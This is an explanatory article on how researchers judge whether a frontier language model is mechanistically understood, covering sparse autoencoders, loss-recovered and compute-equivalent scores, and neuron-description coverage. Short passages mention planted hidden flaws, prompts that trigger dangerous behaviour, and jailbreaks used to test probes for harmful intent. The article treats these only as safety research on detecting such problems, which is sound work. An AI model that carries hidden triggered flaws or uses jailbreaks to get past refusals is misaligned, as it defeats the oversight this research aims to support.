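# Success criteria for saying that a frontier AI model is mechanistically understood

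## What it means to understand a language model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and especially frontier models, the most capable of their time. Nobody yet claims to understand a frontier model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

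Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. This definition includes tasks of very different difficulty, since predicting everything a model will do is far harder than repairing one fault in it.

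### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied a simple case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin".

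The model is a transformer, the network design that most language models share. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which typically has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the final word "is" depends on earlier words such as "capital" and "Dallas". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and combines the numbers in its vector through many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

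The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, and they change with every prompt. Its weights, or parameters, set how strongly one unit affects another, and they stay fixed once training ends. Nobody picks them by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the process, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word trillions of times, while a separate algorithm nudges the weights after each attempt so that the correct answer becomes slightly more likely. The usual measure of error is the loss, averaged over the N tokens of a text:

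loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8, that token adds about 0.22 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.30. A lower sum is better, but this procedure doesn't reward the model for computing in steps that a person could follow.

### Features, circuits and ablation

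Early work looked for such steps in single neurons, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons. This can work because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and these interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

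Researchers call such a direction a feature when it stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. They also use the word for the thing represented, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the vehicle (the direction inside the model) from its content (Texas).

To find features, researchers train a second, smaller kind of network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

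x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training pushes the sum close to x while pushing most of the coefficients a to zero. Ideally, the Dallas prompt would produce a large coefficient on a direction that is active whenever Texas is relevant, and zeros on nearly all the others.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model without showing how a layer produced them. A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the MLP's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders to get a replacement model whose features are easier to read than the original neurons. Their largest set of transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token.

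Researchers assemble these parts into a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. An attribution graph does this for a single prompt, showing which features influenced which others and the output. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of Anthropic's experiments, describes a graph for the Dallas prompt in which the model gets from Dallas to Texas as an intermediate step, and then "Texas" and a feature for "say a capital" together lead to "Austin".

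A graph like this is still a hypothesis, because the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. The standard test is to intervene in the original model. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, its average value, or its value on another input. If the Texas feature does what the graph implies, ablating it should make "Austin" less likely. Researchers can also substitute one concept's values for another's. When Anthropic's team replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" in a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

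### Four choices behind any criterion

Even if the Dallas graph is correct, whether anyone understands Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on four further choices, which people who propose a criterion do not always state.

Researchers have to choose what to explain. The graph covers one output on one prompt. A broader explanation would cover one behaviour, such as answering any question about the capital of a city's state, and the broadest would cover everything the model does. Researchers also have to choose between explaining activations and explaining weights. Sharkey and colleagues object that SAEs take apart the activations, which pass through the model's mechanisms, rather than the weights, which implement them. A researcher could name every feature active on the Dallas prompt and still not know how the weights lead from Dallas to Texas. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the weights of a replacement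 model directly and found them often harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts, although the method worked for the addition of small numbers.

Whether an explanation succeeds also depends on the range of inputs it has to cover. An explanation that holds on 999 ordinary prompts in 1,000 does well on average. But if the remaining prompt contains a phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour, the explanation has missed the case a safety team cares about, and only a worst-case standard would count that as a failure. The choice of inputs also affects the tools. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

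A third choice is who has to understand the model. One person who spent a minute on each of 30 million features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 250 years. A large team could review them all, and so could an algorithm if the explanation were precise enough to run as code. But if only a program can check the whole explanation, it is debatable whether anyone understands the model. Time may not be the only obstacle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which no human could grasp even with good explanations and memory aids. They conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. The field still works on that assumption, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes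 the belief that networks have a human-understandable description as mechanistic interpretability's guiding belief.

Finally, a success criterion must specify how precise an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add, following Nora Belrose, that one must also choose how to measure precision. A maximally precise explanation would reproduce a lot of noise along with the useful pattern. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but it is hardly enough to guarantee that the model is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model. That requires less than complete understanding, and researchers disagree about which of the two to aim for.

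### Access, control and plausible stories

Having a model's weights is not enough to explain how it works, even though a company's engineers can read each weight exactly, repeat any computation, and change any number at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is missing using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. For a neural network, the implementation is a long series of matrix multiplications, and researchers know essentially everything about it. Reasoning such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" belongs to the level of the algorithm, and nobody can read it directly from the multiplications.

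Controlling a model also differs from understanding it. Developers routinely change a model's behaviour by further training, without knowing which mechanisms they have changed. Quanta Magazine reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, they can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing another part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact. The evidence is stronger when an explanation implied beforehand which edit would work and what effects it would have. Sharkey and colleagues' definition reflects the difference between control and understanding because it requires people to achieve their practical goals by using knowledge of the mechanisms.

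A plausible description is perhaps the easiest thing to mistake for understanding, because it can match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. For example, a person doing modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, would add the two numbers and wrap round past twelve. That description fits every correct answer a network gives, but when researchers reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on the task, they found that it used a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the clock-face description has behavioural faithfulness (the same outputs) but lacks explanatory faithfulness (the same steps). Explanatory faithfulness requires that, over a stated set of inputs, the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the model's activations at each layer.

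Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a correct explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations, both of which appeared valid. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* argues that this kind of difficulty calls for a formal framework, because without one researchers cannot objectively verify or compare explanations. Its framework scores an explanation on its faithfulness and complexity.

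### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to be a valid mechanistic one.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it covers the neural network but not the software around it. A chatbot also has a rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool or several models working together. A model-level explanation of the Dallas prompt accounts for the high probability of "Austin", but it would not explain why a chatbot with a search tool looked the answer up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this condition has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems, and an account of the model explains less about a system as the system becomes more elaborate.

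An explanation must be ontic, which in philosophy means that it refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle into it. The causes are in the right order, but there is no aether. An explanation of a language model that relies on a Texas feature meets this criterion only if the feature is really part of the model and not an artefact of the SAE. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about Texas. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent, for instance by inserting the Texas activations into a prompt about another state and getting the model to treat that state as Texas.

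The explanation must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod gets longer when heated because heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. "All metals expand when heated" is a true general law, but it does not describe how this happens. Correlations and statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, also fail to meet the condition.

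Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that a test could show its predictions to be wrong. The Dallas graph meets this criterion because it implies that ablating the Texas feature should make "Austin" less likely, and an experiment could find no change.

The ontic condition is the most contentious of the four. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently, and a single feature in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to recover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Biologists, similarly, study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real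 level. If Williams and colleagues are right, any figure for the share of a model that researchers have described depends on how they divided it.

### The criteria

The four conditions determine whether an explanation is of the right kind, and set no score that it must reach. Researchers have proposed six ways of measuring success:

- Performance kept: researchers swap parts of a model for more readable ones and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text.
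- Share of parts described: they work out how much of the model has a description that is both understandable and correct.
- Share of prompts traced: they count the prompts on which someone can follow the computation from input to answer, as in the Dallas case.
- Causal correctness: they alter the parts that an explanation refers to and check whether the output changes as it should.
- Prediction of behaviour: they use an explanation to work out what the model will do before running it, and compare the result with what it does.
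- Detection of planted flaws: one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another team, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

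## How much performance a readable replacement keeps

To test the first criterion, researchers replace a model's activations at a chosen point with an approximation, usually the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The later layers then use the approximation, and the loss rises if it lacks something they need.

Researchers often make the swap in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. Everything the model has computed by a given layer passes through that vector, so a poor imitation there lowers performance a lot. Researchers can also swap the output of a single MLP or attention block, which is a less demanding test because the rest of the vector stays intact.

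### Loss recovered

A rise in loss from 2 to 3 means little to anyone who doesn't know how bad the loss could get. Researchers therefore compare the replacement with an ablation at the same point:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − replacement loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than the ablation scores 0%. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on ordinary text, 13 when researchers set the residual stream at one layer to zero, and 3 when they replace it with an SAE's reconstruction. The SAE scores (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%.

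That figure depends heavily on the ablated loss of 13, which comes from zeroing the activations. Replacing them with their average over many texts usually does less damage. If that reduced the ablated loss to 7, the same SAE in the same model would recover (7 − 3) / (7 − 2) = 4/5, or 80%.

A loss of 13 from zeroing is realistic. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists losses for Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model's normal loss on the test text is 1.97. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 4 raises it to 13.04, and doing so at layer 28 raises it to 27.87. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. The zeroed model does worse than this because it makes confident predictions that are wrong, so an SAE can do much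 better than zeroing and still be poor.

The fraction of loss recovered also depends on where the replacement is made. Zeroing only the MLP at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B raises the loss only slightly, from 1.970 to 2.046. A replacement that adds 0.05 to the loss would therefore recover 34% at this MLP, but 99.5% in the residual stream at the same layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention this problem and suggest that the raw change in loss may be more informative. They also consider mean ablation a better-justified baseline than zero ablation.

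They used zero ablation anyway, to follow earlier practice. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare a new SAE design with an older one at the same points in the same models, and a different baseline would change the scores but not which SAE is better. The same reasoning doesn't justify reading 91% as the share of the model that researchers have captured.

Critics of that reading often use GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as their example. The formula doesn't depend on how the replacement works, so if GPT-2 replaced GPT-4 entirely, it might well recover around 90% of the loss while lacking most of the abilities that make GPT-4 worth studying. A model can achieve most of the drop in loss from 10.8 just by learning which words are common and which tend to follow one another. The knowledge and reasoning that separate one generation of models from the next account for much smaller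 differences, at the low end of the scale.

### The compute-equivalent score

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a different unit. They ask how much computing power a developer would need to train an ordinary model that is as good as the one with the SAE inserted:

compute-equivalent score = compute to train a model to the replacement's loss / compute used to train the original

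To calculate it, researchers need a scaling law, a curve fitted to models of different sizes that relates training compute to loss. Here is an illustrative one, not fitted to any particular model, in which C is the training compute and a is a constant:

loss = a × C^(−0.05)

Dividing the law for the replacement by the law for the original cancels the constant. Since 1/0.05 is 20, the score is (original loss / replacement loss)^20. If the original has a loss of 2 and the replacement has a loss of 3, the score is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. If the replacement's loss is 2.1, the score is about 38%.

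| Loss with the replacement (original: 2) | Loss recovered, ablated loss 13 | Loss recovered, ablated loss 7 | Compute-equivalent score, illustrative law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 98% | 38% |
| 2.24 | 97.8% | 95% | 10% |
| 3 | 91% | 80% | 0.03% |

From the top row to the bottom row, loss recovered with the harsher baseline falls by 8 percentage points, while the compute-equivalent score falls by a factor of more than a thousand. GPT-2 would no longer score well against GPT-4, because its compute-equivalent score would be the small fraction of GPT-4's compute that corresponds to GPT-2's loss.

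However, the score is expensive to calculate because it requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way on the same kind of data, in addition to the SAE and the model itself. OpenAI had a series of such models for GPT-4, but outsiders rarely have one for a commercial model. Supporters reply that small models are cheap to train compared with the large one, and that several open families already include a range of sizes. Even with the smaller models, the result is sensitive to the fitted curve. A loss of 2.1 would give 30% with an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05, and 50% with 0.07. Many scaling laws also include a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, which changes the conversion again.

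A compute-equivalent score still depends on where the swap takes place. Under the illustrative law, deleting the layer 4 MLP of Pythia-2.8B without replacing it would score 47%. Deleting the attention part of layer 28, which raises the loss only from 1.970 to 1.976, would score 94%. Neither score requires any explanation of what the deleted component does. The score for a replacement is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the score for simple deletion at the same point.

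### The GPT-4 autoencoder

The best-known result on this scale comes from the same paper, which Gao and colleagues first released in 2024 while at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without being devoted entirely to predicting the next token. They trained the SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens, in passages of only 64 tokens each.

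Two changes to the usual design made this size practical. Earlier SAEs kept most coefficients at zero by penalizing large ones, which also made the remaining coefficients too small. Gao and colleagues instead had the SAE keep only the k largest coefficients for each token and set the rest to zero, which let them choose the number of active features directly. The second change reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in some of their tests. They gave the part of the SAE that detects features and the part that rebuilds the activations matching starting values, and they added a training term that uses dead features to model the remaining error. Only 7% of the features in the largest SAE were dead at the end of training.

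They also measured how reconstruction improves with scale. Their error measure is the squared distance between the real activations and the SAE's output, divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so that 1 is useless and 0 is perfect. With C as the SAE's training compute in relation to GPT-4's own, their fit was:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

The exponent is so small that halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The first term is constant, which would mean that this kind of SAE could never capture about 9% of the variation in GPT-4's activations at that layer, however long someone trained it. The constant is an extrapolation, because the SAEs used for the fit took at most around a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a constant term. They suggest that the activations may contain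 other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

In a separate fit for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, the constant depends on how many features can be active at once. It is roughly 0.20 for 32 active features and 0.17 for 256. Allowing more active features improves the imitation but gives a person more to read at every token.

When Gao and colleagues put the 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In a footnote, they report that the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. The two figures are consistent, as the middle row of the table shows. Under the illustrative law, a 10% score corresponds to a rise in loss from 2 to 2.24, which is 97.8% loss recovered against a baseline of 13.

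The 10% figure compares average losses, so it doesn't mean that the SAE contains a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge. A model with a damaged layer may fail at different things from a model that had less training. The figure also covers only one layer. Following a computation through the network requires replacing parts at many layers at once, as Ameisen and colleagues did with a type of transcoder that writes to several layers. Errors made in early layers can then grow in later ones. Gao and colleagues add that passages of 64 tokens may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

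"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that, with the number of active features held fixed, larger models needed larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error less. This may be the paper's most discouraging finding for frontier models. GPT-4, which the paper studied, is now several generations old, so an SAE of the same quality for a current model would presumably have to be much bigger.

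### What an average over web text leaves out

Both scores use the average loss over ordinary text, most of which is easy to predict, so they can stay high even when an SAE destroys a rare skill. For example, if the skill matters for one token in a thousand, such as finding the error in a proof, the loss on those tokens might rise from 0.5 to 5. The overall average would then rise by 0.0045. If the original loss was 2, loss recovered would stay above 99.9% and the compute-equivalent score under the illustrative law would be 96%.

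The loss also depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. On the Dallas prompt, the original model might give "Austin" 80% and "Houston" 10%, while the version with the SAE gives "Austin" 80% and "banana" 10%, and both would have the same loss when the next token is "Austin". To catch such differences, Gao and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. It multiplies each token's original probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, then adds up the results. The divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. But it is still averaged over text, so it has the same difficulty with rare skills.

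Researchers who use an SAE to explain a narrow behaviour can reasonably measure how much of the model's accuracy on that behaviour the SAE preserves, instead of testing it on the whole web. This test is generally harder to pass. Solving a long programming problem, for example, requires many correct steps in a row, so a slightly damaged model can lose most of its accuracy there while its loss on web text barely changes.

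In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) checked whether SAEs with better reconstruction also do better on a set of practical tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, most of them aimed at improving reconstruction for a given number of active features. In one test, they started with a classifier meant to identify people's professions that had also picked up on their gender. They switched off a few SAE features related to gender and measured whether the classifier then identified professions more accurately. It can improve this way only if the SAE has isolated gender in a few features.

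Designs' rankings on reconstruction did not predict their rankings on such tests. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts together in a nested dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs but did best on several tests of whether features match concepts and keep them apart. Its advantage grew with dictionary size. For most other designs, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved loss recovered but made them worse at removing gender information.

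Karvonen and colleagues attribute the decline to the way SAEs reduce the number of features active at once. A feature for words beginning with S might work on 95% of such words and fail on the rest, because more specific features represent those instead. The SAE then uses fewer features at a time without making the reconstruction worse, but anyone who relies on the feature for S will be misled. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is "necessary but not sufficient". Their evidence is limited because the tests cover only concepts for which labelled data exist, and the Matryoshka design had no advantage in the profession test on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

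In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test closer to a safety application. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to try to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and others looked harmful but weren't. The main test used datasets and jailbreaks that were absent from the probes' training data.

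Probes on the original activations were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. Probes limited to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The most direct test of reconstruction used the same kind of probe on the SAE's full output. It also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that information about harmful intent was lost in the reconstruction. A safety team would want that information, but losing it would hardly affect an average over web text. Smith and colleagues mention that the comparison was slightly unfavorable to the SAEs because they had used SAE features to find and remove accidental clues in their training data, which the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned.

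*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied a separate study, also reports that SAE-based probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. It warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

### The error that remains

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions raised its loss more than random changes of the same size did. He called the reconstruction errors pathological. Researchers therefore can't assume that a small error does little harm, as they might if the errors acted like random noise.

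Later work weakened that conclusion. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that used a different baseline, moving the activations in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Against this baseline, the SAE's errors no longer stood out. This is probably because most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on the model, while differences between real activations lie along directions that it uses. SAE errors may therefore not be peculiar, but they still lie in directions that affect the model, and judging them by size alone understates their effect.

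Engels and colleagues studied the errors themselves, which they call dark matter. They collected about 247,000 activations from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and tested how much of an SAE's error they could predict with a linear transformation, which multiplies the original activation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. They could predict about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs, although they had expected to predict little. The predictable part seems to consist partly of features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows.

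In the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable part of the SAE error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features was the same. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this part alone, it reconstructed less of its input than an SAE trained on the predictable part, and its features were less interpretable. Each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part affects the model's behaviour too. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

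This fits the constant term in the GPT-4 scaling law, and it matters for anyone who hopes to reach complete understanding with larger SAEs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in some other layers the persistent part of the error did shrink a little with larger dictionaries, and it also shrank when the SAE could use more features at once. Engels and colleagues tried a better method of choosing coefficients, which reduced the total error slightly but left the persistent part almost unchanged. Predicting the error from SAEs at the preceding parts of the network worked better, but accounted for at most about a tenth of the total. They believe there is still room for better designs.

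In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* listed the approximation error of sparse autoencoders and similar methods among its reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering, and said the error "shows no signs of going away".

### How low the error has to be

The DeepMind team also objects that nobody knows how to interpret a falling error that is still above zero. Its members spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, and their new designs recovered more of the loss with the same number of active features, but they could not say what the improvement had achieved. A perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but they consider it highly unrealistic. No one has established how small the error must be for a given purpose, or what someone could do with an SAE at 97% that they couldn't do at 95%. The team writes that it learned far more from testing SAEs on concrete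 tasks, and it wants ambitious work judged the same way.

The compute-equivalent score addresses part of this objection. It replaces a percentage that has no natural meaning with a comparison to real models, which makes it clear that 10% is far from complete. The practical problem remains, because a safety team can't tell from a score of 10%, or of 50%, whether the missing part includes the mechanism it is worried about.

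*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the use of imperfect measures, while conceding that every existing criterion has flaws. The strictest criteria that supporters of its approach can devise give every current method a score of exactly zero, so they can't show which method is better. Researchers therefore have to work with weaker measures and move to stricter ones as methods improve. This is a good argument for using loss recovered to choose between two SAEs. It gives weaker support to the idea that improving on a weaker measure brings a method closer to passing a strict one, and the results from *SAEBench* give some reason to doubt that it does.

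### Good performance from parts nobody has read

A perfect score would not show that anyone understands the model. The original network is a perfect replacement for itself, but it is also what researchers set out to explain. Gao and colleagues give another example, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could keep a separate entry for every possible activation and use only one at a time. It would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct every activation, but its dictionary would be an unstructured list that taught nobody how the model works.

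Real SAEs are nowhere near that extreme, but several studies from 2026 show a gap between good reconstruction and meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. This is possible because many different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same vector, just as 5 + 7 and 4 + 8 both make 12.

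*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested SAEs on transformers with random weights, which contain no learned concepts. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs on trained models, both on reconstruction and on automatic tests of how well a description fits a feature. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged before the runs settled on the same features. If two SAEs score equally well but contain different features, the score can't be evidence for either set.

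Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap by measuring how much of GPT-2's performance survives when the model runs on the descriptions alone. For each SAE feature, a program collected passages that activate it, cut each passage to the shortest ending that still activated the feature, and checked which of the remaining tokens could be replaced. The resulting simple text pattern serves as the feature's explanation. They then ran GPT-2 with every feature set to the value its pattern predicted, instead of its real value, and measured the loss.

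On this test, a feature helps only if its explanation correctly predicts both when the feature is active and when it isn't. The best of Gao and colleagues' SAEs did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. That is a low bar for a language model, and most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained. The explanations may account for part of the shortfall, since they were short text patterns, which can't express an idea such as sarcasm or a bug in a program. Richer descriptions would probably score higher, but Gao and colleagues did not try them because having a large language model predict every feature's value from an English description would have taken too much compute.

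## How many of the model's parts have a correct description

Another way to measure understanding starts with single parts instead of the model's overall performance. Researchers pick neurons or features at random, write down what each one responds to, and test whether the description is correct:

coverage = parts whose description passes the test / parts tested

Random selection matters because researchers who pick their own examples usually pick clear ones. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trains models specially to have circuits simple enough to understand in about a day. The neurons in those circuits are often easy to describe, but Gao concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that neurons picked at random from the whole model are "generally not nearly as interpretable".

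Published figures for the share of a language model's parts that have a correct description range from under 1% to about 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in how studies decide whether a description is correct.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the procedure, which most later work has followed:

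1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate the neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. The researchers convert the neuron's real activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, counting anything negative as 0.
3. GPT-4 receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted numbers and the real ones, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. This is the description's score.

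Suppose a neuron is fully active on 100 tokens out of 10,000 and silent on the rest. The description "responds to Texas" correctly predicts 64 of the 100, with no false positives. It scores 0.80, even though the other 36 tokens could all be about an unrelated topic, such as plumbing. A description that is too broad also scores 0.80 if it predicts all 100 active tokens and wrongly adds 56 others.

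About 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (0.33%) had a description that scored 0.8 or more. The score is a correlation, and its square gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, so a description that scored 0.8 may have missed about a third of what its neuron did.

A description could also predict a neuron's activations well but be irrelevant to the neuron's role in the model. To check for this, the OpenAI team set single neurons to chosen values and measured how GPT-2 XL's output changed. This takes far more computing, and the results agreed with the correlation scores well enough for the team to keep using those. The team also acknowledged that this score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that tends to occur with it, a weakness that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) emphasizes. A neuron for cowboy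 hats might be described as a neuron for Texas if the test passages usually mention the two together, and the description would then fail on a story about ranchers in Montana.

Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash to make the predictions and attributes most of the variation in scores to procedural choices like this one. Two teams could therefore report different coverage for the same neurons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests for shortcuts in the data, and one of its controls is a scoring model trained with the description left blank. If that model still does well, it must be using something other than the description. For example, the passages that activate a feature may tend to be longer than the ones that don't.

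### Putting the predictions back into the model

Gao wants descriptions to pass a harder test. Researchers would predict activations from the descriptions, as in the 2023 procedure, then replace the real activations with the predicted ones and check whether the model still performs as well.

Substituting predicted activations into the model is a more demanding test than correlating them with the real ones. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can score a perfect 1, but they would severely disrupt the model if substituted without correction. Substitution also covers many parts at once, so their errors add up. If every neuron in a layer had a description that scored exactly 0.8, the predictions would miss 36% of the variation in that layer even after the best possible rescaling, and later layers would receive these incomplete predictions as input. The substitution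 test also penalizes a description for missing a rare activation if that activation has a large effect on the output.

The test is more lenient in one respect, because a neuron with two unrelated functions can pass if its description lists both correctly. The test measures whether people know what a part does, so the description doesn't have to be tidy.

Gao and colleagues ran an early version of this test with text patterns in GPT-2. They avoided English descriptions because of the computation required. Testing such descriptions on GPT-2 XL would take 307,200 predictions per token, or about 307 million for a 1,000-token passage. That may be why the published claims of high coverage are based on easier tests.

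### From 1.7% to 90%

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire published an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", arguing that single neurons mostly have clear meanings. He had earlier started OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons and helped write the 2020 work that made many researchers doubt that single neurons have clear meanings. The Hindustan Times reports his figures for GPT-2 XL, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's figures for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model.

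| Year | Model | What researchers examined | Share that passed | What counted as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% | GPT-4's description predicted the activations well enough |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% | The neuron has one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles", in a preliminary audit | About 90% | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

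In Qwen3-32B, another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including the open model Kimi K3.

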